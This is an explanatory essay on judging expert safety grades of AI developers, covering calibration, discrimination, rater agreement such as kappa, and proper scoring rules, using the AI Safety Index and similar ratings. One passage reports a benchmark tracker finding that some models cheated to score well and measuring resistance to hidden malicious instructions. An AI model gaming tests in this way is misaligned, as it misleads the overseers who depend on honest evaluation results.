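# Calibration of expert grades and categories for AI developers and AI capabilities

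## What would it mean for an expert's grade to be calibrated?

Experts often sort AI developers and AI systems into categories. Review panels give companies letter grades for safety, developers announce that a new model has reached a "High" level of danger in some field, and forecasters write that a capability is "likely" to arrive within two years. Meteorologists and medical researchers look for calibration in forecasts, which is the agreement between the stated probabilities and how often the events then happen. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) gives the usual illustration that an event should occur in about 80% of the cases to which a forecaster gave a probability of about 80%. It is less obvious how this applies to a letter grade, since an expert who gives a C+ normally states no probability.

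Suppose a panel gives a developer a C+ for safety, and within a year one of the developer's models causes a serious incident, such as breaking into a hospital's computers during a routine task. Some people will conclude that the panel was too generous, and others will reply that a C+ was not a good grade. The incident can't settle the disagreement, because the panel never said how likely an incident was. Even if it had, a single incident would disprove its estimate only if that estimate was zero. If the panel had said 10%, for example, about one in ten developers with a C+ should have a serious incident within a year, and this developer could be one of them.

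The incident is still some evidence. If one expert had said 10% and another 30%, the incident would be three times as probable on the second expert's number, and an observer should shift towards that expert accordingly. A C+ with no probability attached gives no such ratio. Selection is also a problem, since people recall the C+ because of the incident, and few go back to count the other C+ developers that had no incident or the B developers that had one.

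### Calibration and discrimination

A rating is a judgement that places a developer or a system in one of several categories. Most ratings of AI use ordered categories. A C is worse than a B and better than a D, but the order doesn't define how much worse or better. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a nonprofit's graded comparison of nine AI companies, counts an A as 4.0 and an A- as 3.7 to average its reviewers' letter grades, but the numerical distance between grades is only a convention.

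Testing a rating against what happens later requires an outcome event that people can check and a horizon, which is the period within which the event must occur to count. The base rate is the frequency of the event among all cases. Calibration is how closely the probability attached to each category matches the frequency of the event among the cases in that category. Discrimination is how well the categories separate the cases in which the event occurs from those in which it does not.

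A panel can easily have one of these without the other. The table below shows invented results for two panels that grade the same 60 cases. Each case is one developer followed for one year, and the event is a serious incident within that year. Each panel puts 20 cases in each grade and, unlike real safety panels, states a probability for each grade.

| Grade | Cases | Oslo panel: stated probability | Oslo panel: incidents | Lima panel: stated probability | Lima panel: incidents |
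|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 2% | 2 (10%) | 25% | 5 (25%) |
| B | 20 | 5% | 5 (25%) | 30% | 6 (30%) |
| C | 20 | 11% | 11 (55%) | 35% | 7 (35%) |
| All | 60 | 6% on average | 18 (30%) | 30% on average | 18 (30%) |

The Oslo panel discriminates well, since its C developers had more than five times as many incidents as its A developers. But its probabilities are too low by a factor of five in every grade. They implied three or four incidents in total, and there were eighteen. The Lima panel's probabilities match the observed frequencies exactly, but its grades barely distinguish dangerous developers from safe ones.

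One common way to measure discrimination is to pair every case that had an incident with every case that did not, and count how often the incident case had the worse grade. There are 18 × 42 = 756 such pairs. In the Oslo grades, the incident case had the worse grade in 453 pairs, the same grade in 210 and the better grade in 93. Counting ties as half gives 558 out of 756, or 0.74. The Lima grades give 0.55. Medical researchers call this figure the AUC (area under the curve). A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Only the order of the stated probabilities affects the score, so the Oslo panel could have multiplied all of its probabilities by five and still scored 0.74.

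This also means the Oslo panel's fault is easier to fix than the Lima panel's. Anyone with the table can replace 2%, 5% and 11% with 10%, 25% and 55%, and the grades become useful forecasts, provided the next 60 cases resemble these. Relabelling can't fix the Lima grades, because they don't contain the necessary information. In the extreme case, a panel could put every developer in one category, state the base rate of 30%, and be perfectly calibrated without telling readers anything about any particular company.

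Miscalibration can change decisions even when a model discriminates well. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes two models that doctors in the United Kingdom could use to predict heart disease and stroke over ten years. In a test on 2 million patients, the models discriminated about equally well, with AUCs of 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but NICE Framingham overestimated risk. If treatment started at a predicted risk of 20%, QRISK2-2011 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74. NICE Framingham would select 206, almost twice as many, even though its AUC was slightly higher. A regulator who tightened supervision whenever a developer's stated risk passed some fixed level would have the same problem. *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* reports a similar pattern for five models that predict deep vein thrombosis.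 Their AUCs all lay between 0.81 and 0.84, but one model overestimated the risk in parts of its range and another underestimated it.

With only 20 cases per grade, some of the pattern in such a table will be luck. If the true risk were 30% in all three Lima grades, the number of incidents in a grade would fall between three and nine about 92% of the time, so counts of 5, 6 and 7 are no evidence of discrimination. The Oslo panel's error in grade C is beyond doubt, since 11 or more incidents in 20 cases would occur about twice in a million tries if the true risk were 11%. The evidence of error in grade A is much weaker, since two or more incidents would occur about 6% of the time if the true risk were 2%.

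These sums assume that the cases are independent. Dimitriadis and colleagues make the same assumption for their error bands and warn that it may not hold in practice. It would be doubtful here, because the same company graded in successive years is not really a new case. Grading nine companies once a year would also take nearly seven years to fill a table of 60. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the event and 200 without it for a precise calibration curve. Checking three grades takes fewer cases than a full curve, but probably still more than a handful of companies will soon supply.

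### Three things an expert can mean by a category

Checking an expert's grades for calibration requires an event, a time horizon, a population of cases, and a probability for each category. How many of these are missing depends on what the expert meant by the grade.

An expert who writes that something is "likely" is making a forecast without giving a number. "It is likely that an AI system will cause a blackout in a major city before 2029" specifies an event and a time horizon, although someone must still decide what counts as a blackout and as a cause. If the expert adds that "likely" means 70%, readers can pool the statement with other "likely" statements and compare the share that came true with 70%. "Rapid progress is likely" is much harder to check because it lacks an event and a time horizon as well as a number.

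A safety grade is a judgement of a company's current performance. The Future of Life Institute describes its index as an assessment of how responsibly companies develop and deploy advanced systems. Its reviewers used evidence collected up to 3 June 2026 and graded companies against absolute performance standards. They did not name any future event or time period. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) rightly cautioned that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform in production.

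A reader can still turn such a grade into a forecast by adding the missing details, for instance "a C+ means a 15% chance of a serious incident within twelve months, and an F means 40%". But if 40% of the C+ developers then have incidents, the error is in the reader's forecast, because the panel never gave the 15% figure.

Unlike calibration, discrimination can be tested without probabilities. Once an event, a time horizon and a population are specified, anyone can check whether worse grades went with more incidents. The expectation that they should is still the reader's inference. Only incidents after the grade can count, because the index already includes an indicator for major safety incidents and the company's response to them, which builds in some association with past incidents.

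The remaining kind of statement is that a system or a field has reached some threshold or stage, as when a developer declares that a model is at "High" under its safety framework (its published policy for identifying and limiting severe risks). This is also about the present, but it is closer to a matter of fact than a merit grade is, because the model either can or cannot do the thing that defines the level. Testing the declaration requires a definition precise enough for an outsider to apply, a later check that does not simply repeat the developer's own, and a deadline for that check. Such a definition is often lacking. The Future of Life Institute reports that thresholds in the published frameworks are rarely quantitative, which leaves it largely unclear what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards.

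Given a sharp definition, each declaration is one of the four results that *Forecast verification*, a guide by meteorologists, uses for yes-or-no forecasts: a hit, a miss, a false alarm or a correct negative. Counting these shows how often the developer was right, but it does not show calibration unless the developer also said how sure it was, for example "90% confident that this model is below High". A high count of false alarms does not prove bad judgement either. *Forecast verification* notes that deliberately overforecasting a rare event may be justified when a miss has serious consequences, as with fog at airports. A developer that declares a level as a precaution, because it cannot rule the capability out, is in much the same position, so its declaration should not be read as "more likely than not".

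The horizon and the population usually get too little care. A grade that implies a 10% risk over one year implies a much higher risk over five, so a result "at some point later" can't test either estimate. *Forecast verification* warns that pooling unlike cases can hide differences in how well a forecast works and skew the result towards the most common conditions in the sample. A pool that mixed companies serving hundreds of millions of people with companies that had barely released a product would have this problem.

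Good calibration in one population may also fail to carry over to another. Van Calster and colleagues report on a model for blocked coronary arteries whose developers used patients from 18 European and American centres, 31% of whom had the disease. Researchers then tested the model in Innsbruck, where 44% of patients had the disease. Its predictions were too high overall and too extreme, although the higher disease rate might have suggested they would be too low. If calibration can fail between hospitals, probabilities fitted to the AI developers of 2024 should not be trusted for those of 2027 without a fresh check.

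### Agreement, validity and calibration

When seven reviewers all give a developer a C+, they show rater agreement, meaning that different experts' ratings of the same case coincide. Agreement is useful because a grade that depends on which reviewer read the file is not much use. But it doesn't confirm that the grade is right, since reviewers who read the same file can share the same mistake. Statisticians often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which compares the number of matches with the number expected by chance. Meteorologists use the same formula, which they call the Heidke skill score, to compare forecasts with the weather. The formula tests an expert's accuracy only when the expert's ratings are compared with what actually happened, rather than with another expert's opinion.

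A rating is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement*, a history of the idea, quotes roughly this definition from Kelley in 1927. It also records that by the 1920s testers called a test valid for any criterion it estimated accurately. The two definitions have different implications for safety grades. If the panel set out to measure responsible practice, its grade is valid when responsible companies get better grades, whatever happens afterwards. If the criterion is future incidents, the grade is valid only so far as it predicts them. Educational testers now mostly attach validity to a particular interpretation and use of a score. This seems a sensible way to treat a C+ too, since it may be a valid summary of a company's published practices but an invalid guide to next year's accidents.

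A rating can have any of these properties without the others. Reviewers who unconsciously gave higher grades for longer safety documents would agree closely with one another but measure the wrong thing. An analyst who looked only at how many people use each company's products might produce well-calibrated forecasts of incidents, because more use creates more opportunities for something to go wrong, but the analyst would have learned nothing about which companies behave responsibly.

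That last example also shows that a merit grade can be sound without predicting anything. Suppose a careful developer has one serious incident per 100 million conversations and a careless one has five. If the careful developer handles 500 million conversations in a year and the careless one handles 20 million, we would expect five incidents from the careful developer and one from the careless one. A panel that gave the careful developer the better grade would be right about its conduct, but its grades would rank the two developers in the wrong order as a forecast of incident counts. Reporting can have a similar effect, because a company that looks for failures and publishes them will appear to have more failures than a company that does neither.

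This defence supports the grade only as a judgement of conduct, and most people who consult a safety grade presumably want to know about danger too. Suppose that, over many cases and after allowing for differences in usage and reporting, developers with good grades had just as many serious incidents as developers with bad ones. The panel could still say that it had described their practices accurately, but it would find it much harder to argue that those practices were the ones that mattered for safety.

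## How are AI developers graded, and do the graders agree?

The C+ in these examples is a real grade that the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in July 2026 in the Summer 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index. The other eight companies all got lower grades. That edition is the fourth since 2024, and in early December 2026 it was still the latest one listed on the institute's home page.

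### How the AI Safety Index works

The institute's staff first choose the companies and the indicators. Most of the nine companies are included because they have released some of the most capable models, but the staff also want at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. The 37 indicators fall into six domains. The table gives an example from each domain and Anthropic's grades in the last two editions. The older grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

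| Domain | Indicators in 2026 | Example of an indicator | Anthropic, Winter 2025 | Anthropic, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities | B | C+ |
| Current Harms | 9 | Results on safety benchmarks | C+ | B- |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | Measurable thresholds that trigger a response | C+ | B- |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Support for outside safety research | D | D+ |
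| Governance & Accountability | 4 | Quality of the whistleblowing policy | B- | B |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Signing the EU's code of practice | A- | B+ |

For the 2026 edition, the staff took their evidence mostly from public documents. They also sent the nine companies a 35-question survey, which five answered. They sorted the evidence into grading sheets and sent these to seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance institute at Oxford.

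Each expert gives a company a single letter grade for a whole domain instead of scoring the 37 indicators one by one, and decides how much each indicator should matter. Because the standards are absolute, every company could in principle get an A. Not every expert grades every domain. The institute averages the experts' grades within each domain, then averages the six domain grades. It publishes these averages but keeps each expert's grades confidential.

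The last step gives each domain a sixth of the total, however many indicators it contains. If an expert weighed the indicators within a domain evenly, each of the four in Existential Safety would make up 1/24 of the total and each of the ten in Information Sharing 1/60. Supporting outside safety research would then count two and a half times as much as signing the EU's code of practice. This ratio follows from how the staff grouped the indicators, though it may well be the right one.

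### How much a letter leaves out

The Future of Life Institute publishes a number beside every overall letter, so readers can check how much the letter leaves out.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | -0.01 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | -0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) | -0.07 |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) | +0.22 |
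| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) | -0.24 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) | -0.11 |
| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) | -0.52 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) | -0.55 |
| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 (F) | |

All these letters are consistent with rounding down. A B- is worth 2.7 and a C+ 2.3, so Anthropic's 2.66 counts as a C+ although it is only 0.04 short of a B-. Rounding to the nearest letter would be just as defensible and would raise the grades of six of the nine companies: Anthropic to a B-, OpenAI to a C+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud to a D, and xAI and DeepSeek to a D-. Only Mistral would still fail, so one of the institute's main findings, that three companies fail, depends partly on the rounding convention.

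OpenAI dropped from C+ to C because its score fell by 0.03, while Google DeepMind kept its C even though its score fell by more than twice as much. The institute's table marks OpenAI's change with the same downward arrow as DeepSeek's, although DeepSeek's score fell eighteen times as much. OpenAI and Google DeepMind now both have a C, but a gain of 0.02 would raise OpenAI to a C+ and a loss of 0.02 would lower Google DeepMind to a C-.

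OpenAI's drop of 0.03 is much too small to attribute to anything the company did. One expert could have caused it. If five experts graded a domain and one of them marked OpenAI a full letter lower than in the previous edition, the domain average would fall by 0.20 and the overall score by 0.033. Between the editions, two of the eight experts also left, one new expert joined, and the staff added two indicators to Current Harms.

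A developer's overall letter can also stay the same when all of its domain grades change. Between the two editions, four of Anthropic's six domain grades rose and two fell, and its total changed by 0.01. Readers can't tell from the letters whether the total rose or fell. Anthropic's six published letters average 2.50 for Winter 2025 and 2.55 for Summer 2026, but the institute's unrounded figures show a small fall. In Risk Assessment, Anthropic and OpenAI both have a C+, but the institute reports that OpenAI leads.

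The index is still useful. The gap between Anthropic and Mistral is 2.33 points, which no choice of rounding would close. There is also some stability at the top, where the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) gave Anthropic 2.64, OpenAI 2.10 and Google DeepMind 1.76. But the scores are better than the letter grades for testing against later events, because the letters exaggerate some small differences between companies and hide some larger ones.

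### Three other ratings

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, grades more narrowly. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) rated the published safety frameworks of twelve developers and nothing else those developers had published. They used 65 weighted criteria derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the framework states how much risk the company will accept, which for biological risks might be a number of deaths.

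Each criterion gets 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A criterion the framework barely acknowledges gets 10%, and one it addresses moderately but with important gaps gets 50%. Firm commitments earn more than phrases like "we may consider". One researcher scored three of the four groups of criteria, another scored the fourth, and two more reviewed all the scores. The team then revised the scores until disagreements were minimal.

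The totals ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The benchmark is deliberately aspirational, so even a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score only 51%. The scores are also becoming outdated. Anthropic's is for a version of its framework that it replaced in February 2026, and the Future of Life Institute notes that SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026.

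AI Lab Watch (2025) is a website on which Zach Stein-Perlman scores what companies do to avert catastrophic risks, including their conduct as well as their documents. Its scorecard of July 2025 had seven categories, with weights from 27% for risk assessment down to 6% for planning. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 27%. In his launch post, *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman (2025) wrote that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and saw the scorecard mostly as a collection of information. One commenter asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean, which is a fair question about all of these ratings. Stein-Perlman told another commenter that the numbers are much better than nothing and better than any existing substitute. That seems right if readers use them to navigate the evidence, which is more or less what he recommends.

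The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures how much AI developers disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) checked 13 companies against 100 indicators, such as whether a company discloses the energy used in training or publishes a policy to protect whistleblowers. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, though the team also made several indicators harder to meet (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). A high score doesn't mean a company is safe, since a company could fully disclose that it does very little about safety.

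### What scoring documents cannot detect

All four ratings rely heavily on what companies publish. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that, because they take frameworks at face value, they may underrate a company with strong internal practices but sparse documents, and overrate one that promises a lot but doesn't follow through. They cite xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without a model card (a document reporting a model's properties and test results), although its framework had committed it to sharing such results. They also check whether a process exists but not whether it is any good, so a company that sets its danger threshold far too high still gets credit for having one.

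They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi that came third with 24%. A framework is likely to do well on the criteria of people who helped write it, whatever the company does in practice.

The AI Safety Index draws on more kinds of evidence, including news reports and benchmark results, but the institute says it cannot verify companies' claims and must assume official reports are truthful. It also finds it hard to tell poor transparency from poor safety, which could affect scores considerably. The five companies that answered the survey in 2026 took the top five places, and the four that didn't took the bottom four. Meta answered in 2026 but not in Winter 2025, and its score rose. xAI did the reverse, and its score fell by almost half.

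Careful companies may be more willing to answer surveys. Answering is also one of the 37 indicators, but a single indicator is unlikely to explain a difference that large. Alternatively, experts may give credit for what they can see. Wan and colleagues similarly found that companies that prepared their own transparency reports scored considerably higher. That is appropriate for a transparency index, but on a safety index it means that part of a company's grade may reflect its relations with the graders.

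Testing the models directly avoids some of these problems. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker from the startup Gray Swan that runs 17 benchmarks on AI models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated to score well at a rate of 0.8%, compared with 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. But another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, was the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the content it processed. A developer's position therefore depends on the model and the hazard being tested, and benchmarks like these cannot show whether a developer's board would stop a dangerous release.

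### Where the rankings diverge

Five companies appear in the AI Safety Index, in SaferAI's study and on AI Lab Watch.

| Company | AI Safety Index, Summer 2026 | SaferAI | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 34% | 27% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 33% | 17% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 20% | 21% |
| Meta | 1.32 | 21% | 5% |
| xAI | 0.65 | 16% | 3% |

Five companies can be paired in ten ways. SaferAI and AI Lab Watch rank eight of the ten pairs in the same order, and the AI Safety Index agrees with each of them on nine. Two random rankings would agree on five pairs on average. So the raters agree fairly well about order, at least for these five companies.

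The grades are not independent, however. The institute's staff used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for the Safety Frameworks domain, and AI Lab Watch's tracking of safety research for the Existential Safety domain. The institute's own experts did all the scoring, but some of the agreement probably comes from this shared material.

The sharpest disagreement is about Meta. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas AI Lab Watch's scorecard of 13 July 2025 gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 21% (SaferAI's study quotes the latter as 20%). Stelling and colleagues explain that the ratings measure different things. Meta's framework describes specific threat scenarios and commits the company to more detailed monitoring after release, while Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases that leave the company discretion. Other raters also count research and model cards, which SaferAI's study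 left out.

The AI Lab Watch scorecard largely supports this. Google DeepMind scored 29% on risk assessment and Meta scored 1%. This category has a weight of 27%, so it accounts for 7.6 of the 16 points between their overall scores. Research that helps others with safety accounts for another 3.9 points.

That explanation is incomplete, because the institute's Safety Frameworks domain covers much the same subject as SaferAI's study and uses SaferAI's indicators, yet its experts also graded Google DeepMind higher, at C+ to D+ in Winter 2025 and C to C- in Summer 2026. They may have read later versions of the documents, weighed the indicators differently, or judged the same passages differently. Outsiders can't tell which without the experts' individual grades and weights.

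SaferAI's one-point gap between Meta and Google DeepMind is also too small to support a strong conclusion. Raising a company's score from 25% to 50% on a criterion of average weight adds about 0.4 points to its total, so three such judgements could reverse the order. Different weights could also reverse it, since SaferAI weighs its four groups of criteria equally. If risk treatment (the measures a company takes to reduce risk) counted for 40% and the other three groups for 20% each, Google DeepMind would lead Meta by 21.6% to 21.0%.

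The transparency index ranks developers differently from the other ratings. Among the six companies covered in all three editions, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, when OpenAI was second to last. DeepSeek has a failing grade on the AI Safety Index but is in the same middle group for transparency as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. These results aren't contradictory, but which developer is "best" differs by rating and depends on what the reader means by "best".

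### How to measure agreement between raters

Comparing whole ratings in this way mixes differences in what they cover with differences in judgement. To isolate the differences in judgement, two or more people must rate the same cases on the same scale without consulting each other. The table shows invented results for two reviewers who each graded ten companies.

| | Second reviewer: B | Second reviewer: C | Second reviewer: D |
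|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: B | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| First reviewer: C | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| First reviewer: D | 0 | 1 | 2 |

They chose the same grade for six companies out of ten. But some matches would occur even if both had drawn their grades from a hat. Each reviewer gave three Bs, four Cs and three Ds, so the expected share of chance matches is 0.3² + 0.4² + 0.3² = 0.34. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the reviewers actually filled:

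kappa = (observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement) = (0.60 - 0.34) / (1 - 0.34) = 0.39

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

Plain kappa counts every mismatch equally, which is a poor fit for grades because B against D is a worse disagreement than B against C. Weighted kappa gives distant mismatches a larger penalty. In the common quadratic version, the penalty is the square of the distance, so it is 1 for adjacent grades and 4 for B against D. The four mismatches in the table are all adjacent, so their penalties total 4, or 0.4 per company. Chance alone would produce an adjacent mismatch 48% of the time and a distant one 18% of the time, for an average penalty of 0.48 × 1 + 0.18 × 4 = 1.2. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 - 0.4/1.2 = 0.67. If the four mismatches had all been B against D, with the same number of each grade,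 plain kappa would still be 0.39 but weighted kappa would be -0.33, which is worse than chance.

The choice of weights can therefore change how well raters appear to agree, and small samples add to the problem. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that two raters scored seven mechanisms for governing AI on a four-point scale, matching on five and differing by one point on two. Unweighted kappa was 0.53, linearly weighted kappa was 0.63, and quadratically weighted kappa was 0.74. If the raters had agreed on one more mechanism, the quadratic figure would have been 0.87. The paper sensibly reports the raw matches alongside kappa. A panel that grades nine companies in one domain has only two more cases than this.

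Cohen's kappa compares two raters who have both rated everything. Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of raters and allows missing ratings, so it would suit a panel like the institute's, in which some experts skip some domains. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. If the categories are ordered, grades that are further apart count as greater disagreement. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) used alpha for 16 volunteers who rated how fully developers and others report evaluations of AI systems. Alpha was 0.75 for reports published at a model's release and 0.83 for later ones.

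The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the cases rather than from differences between raters or noise. If a single rater's reliability by this measure is r, the reliability of the average of k raters is kr / (1 + (k - 1)r). With r = 0.5, the average of seven raters has a reliability of 3.5/4, or about 0.88. A panel whose members often disagree can therefore still produce a fairly dependable average, which is the best argument for having seven experts.

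Averaging expert ratings doesn't always make them reliable, though. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) describes three experts who rated AI responses for a mental health safety test. The reliability of a single rater was 0.087 on whether the AI kept proper boundaries and gave ethical disclaimers, and averaging all three raised it only to 0.223. Krippendorff's alpha was -0.203, and Krippendorff considers anything below 0.67 too unreliable to draw conclusions from. The paper traces the disagreement to principled differences between clinical approaches, which led some raters to score high where others scored low. The disagreement was worst on the items with the highest stakes. The average of such ratings may be a middle value that none of the experts would defend. This could easily happen in the institute's Existential Safety domain, because experts on AI differ at least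 as deeply about existential risk, but the published grades don't include enough information to check.

### Agreement figures for the four ratings

The transparency index is the only one of the four ratings with published agreement figures. For each edition, two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, then discussed disagreements until they reached consensus. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) reports 85.2% agreement over 1,000 pairs of company and indicator, with a kappa of 0.67. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) reports 85.3% over 1,400 pairs. Wan and colleagues had 138 disagreements over 1,300 pairs in 2025, or 89.4% agreement.

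The kappa for 2023 implies that chance alone would have produced about 55% agreement. That fits two scorers who each awarded the point about a third of the time, and the average final score that year was 37 out of 100. For 2025, kappa would be a little under 0.8 if each scorer awarded points at roughly the final average rate. Both values indicate good agreement. Percentage agreement is less informative on its own because it doesn't account for chance. On an index where companies met only one indicator in ten, chance agreement would be 82%, and the same 85.2% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.18.

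Graders for the AI Safety Index may not agree as closely. Two members of one research team who check whether a company disclosed its energy use have an easier task than seven experts from different fields who must each choose one letter grade for a company's whole approach to existential safety, using their own weights. The contrast between the volunteers who rated reporting and the mental health experts also suggests that agreement depends on the task, but two studies are too few to establish a rule.

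An outsider can't calculate agreement for the other three ratings. AI Lab Watch appears to reflect one person's judgement, so there is no second rater to compare. SaferAI's team revised its scores until little disagreement remained, which guarantees high agreement in the final scores, and its account of the method gives no figure for the initial disagreement. The team did publish its reasons for all 780 scores, so another group could score the same frameworks afresh and measure its agreement with SaferAI.

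The institute keeps its experts' individual grades confidential, which makes their agreement harder to assess. An average of 2.0 in a domain could mean that all seven experts gave a C, or that three gave an A, two a D and two an F. Readers would presumably treat these cases very differently, but they look the same in the published table.

No one can calculate a margin of error without the experts' individual grades. As a guess, suppose that the grades for the same company and domain have a standard deviation of 0.7, and that all seven experts grade every company in every domain. The standard error of a domain average would then be 0.26. For the overall score, it would be about 0.11 if each expert's errors in the six domains were unrelated, and 0.26 if an expert who was harsh in one domain was equally harsh in all of them. OpenAI's fall of 0.03 would be too small to distinguish from error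 in either case. The gap of 0.27 between OpenAI and Google DeepMind might still be meaningful, because largely the same experts graded both, and a generally harsh expert would lower both scores.

The same grades would show whether the experts judged each of the six domains separately. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026), which rates commercial AI products by panel, warns that very similar scores on unrelated dimensions can be a sign of a halo effect, where a rater's general impression influences every score. It could not calculate agreement between its own raters because their individual ratings no longer exist, and it lists this as a required improvement. On the AI Safety Index, Anthropic leads five of the six domains and Mistral has an F in five. These grades may reflect real differences between the companies in each domain, but experts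 who already had a favourable view of Anthropic and a low one of Mistral would give much the same grades.

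## How is a forecast over ordered categories scored?

None of these four ratings gives a probability for every category. When an expert does give one for each, others can score the forecast once the outcome is clear. A scoring rule turns the forecast and the outcome into a single number. The scores below all measure error, so lower is better.

The choice of scoring rule can change what experts write down. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that weather forecasters often had to choose between ignoring the scoring system and "playing the system" by forecasting something other than what they expected. Suppose an expert believes that an event has a 70% chance, and the score is the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42.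 Stating 100% gives a lower expected score, 0.30, so the expert does better by exaggerating.

A proper scoring rule removes this temptation. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, and as strictly proper if any other report gives them a worse expected score.

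### Three proper scores

Suppose three experts forecast whether AI progress over the next two years will be slow, moderate or rapid, and it turns out to be rapid.

| Expert | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Ranked probability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.78 | 1.74 | 0.53 |
| Ben | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.78 | 1.74 | 0.74 |
| Cara | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.67 | 1.58 | 0.56 |

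The Brier score adds up the squared errors over all the categories:

Brier score = Σ (p_j - o_j)²

Here p_j is the probability of category j, and o_j is 1 for the category that occurred and 0 for the others. Ana's score is 0.2² + 0.5² + (0.3 - 1)² = 0.78. The score runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for complete confidence in the wrong category. To see that it is proper, let q_j be what the expert really believes. The expected score is then

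1 - Σ q_j² + Σ (p_j - q_j)²

The expert controls only the last sum, which is zero when p matches q and positive otherwise. If Ana believes the probabilities she gave, her expected score is 0.62. Her expected score would rise to 1.00 if she instead put all the probability on "moderate" because it seems most likely.

The logarithmic score uses only the probability of the category that occurred:

Logarithmic score = -log₂(p of the category that occurred)

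Ana and Ben both gave "rapid" 0.3, so both score 1.74. Reporting p when you believe q adds Σ q_j log₂(q_j / p_j) to your expected score. This penalty is never negative, because ln x is at most x - 1. Applying that to each p_j / q_j shows that Σ q_j ln(p_j / q_j) is at most Σ p_j - Σ q_j, which is zero. The penalty is zero only when p and q are the same.

The ranked probability score takes account of the order of the categories. It replaces each probability with a running total and compares the totals at every cut-off between categories:

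Ranked probability score = Σ (P_i - O_i)²

P_i is the probability of category i or any lower one, and O_i is 1 if the outcome was in that range and 0 if it wasn't. The two cut-offs are "slow or not" and "rapid or not". Ana gave 0.2 to slow and 0.7 to slow or moderate, neither of which happened, so she scores 0.2² + 0.7² = 0.53. Ben scores 0.5² + 0.7² = 0.74. The score is proper because each cut-off is a yes-or-no question scored by squared error, and forecasters minimise their expected error on each question by reporting the probability they believe.

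Some works, such as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), divide the total by the number of cut-offs. This would give Ana 0.265 and Ben 0.37. The ranking is the same, but scores from different publications may not be comparable.

The Brier and logarithmic scores also treat small probabilities very differently. If one expert gave a disaster a 1% chance, another gave it 0.01%, and the disaster happened, their squared errors on that yes-or-no question would be 0.98 and 1.00, but their logarithmic scores would be 6.6 and 13.3. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei, 2023) explains that the Brier score gives equal weight to every probability at which someone might act, while the logarithmic score gives heavy weight to those near 0% and 100%. The logarithmic score therefore seems better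 for forecasts of rare disasters, although a single event can dominate an expert's average. If the disaster happened, an expert who had said 0% would receive an infinite penalty, which no number of later successes could offset.

### When a near miss should count

Ana and Ben differ only in how they divided the 70% they did not give to "rapid". The Brier and logarithmic scores don't depend on the order of the categories, so swapping the positions of "slow" and "moderate" would not change them. Ana gets a better ranked probability score than Ben because she put more of that 70% on the category next to the outcome. Her score is even slightly better than Cara's, although Cara gave "rapid" a higher probability.

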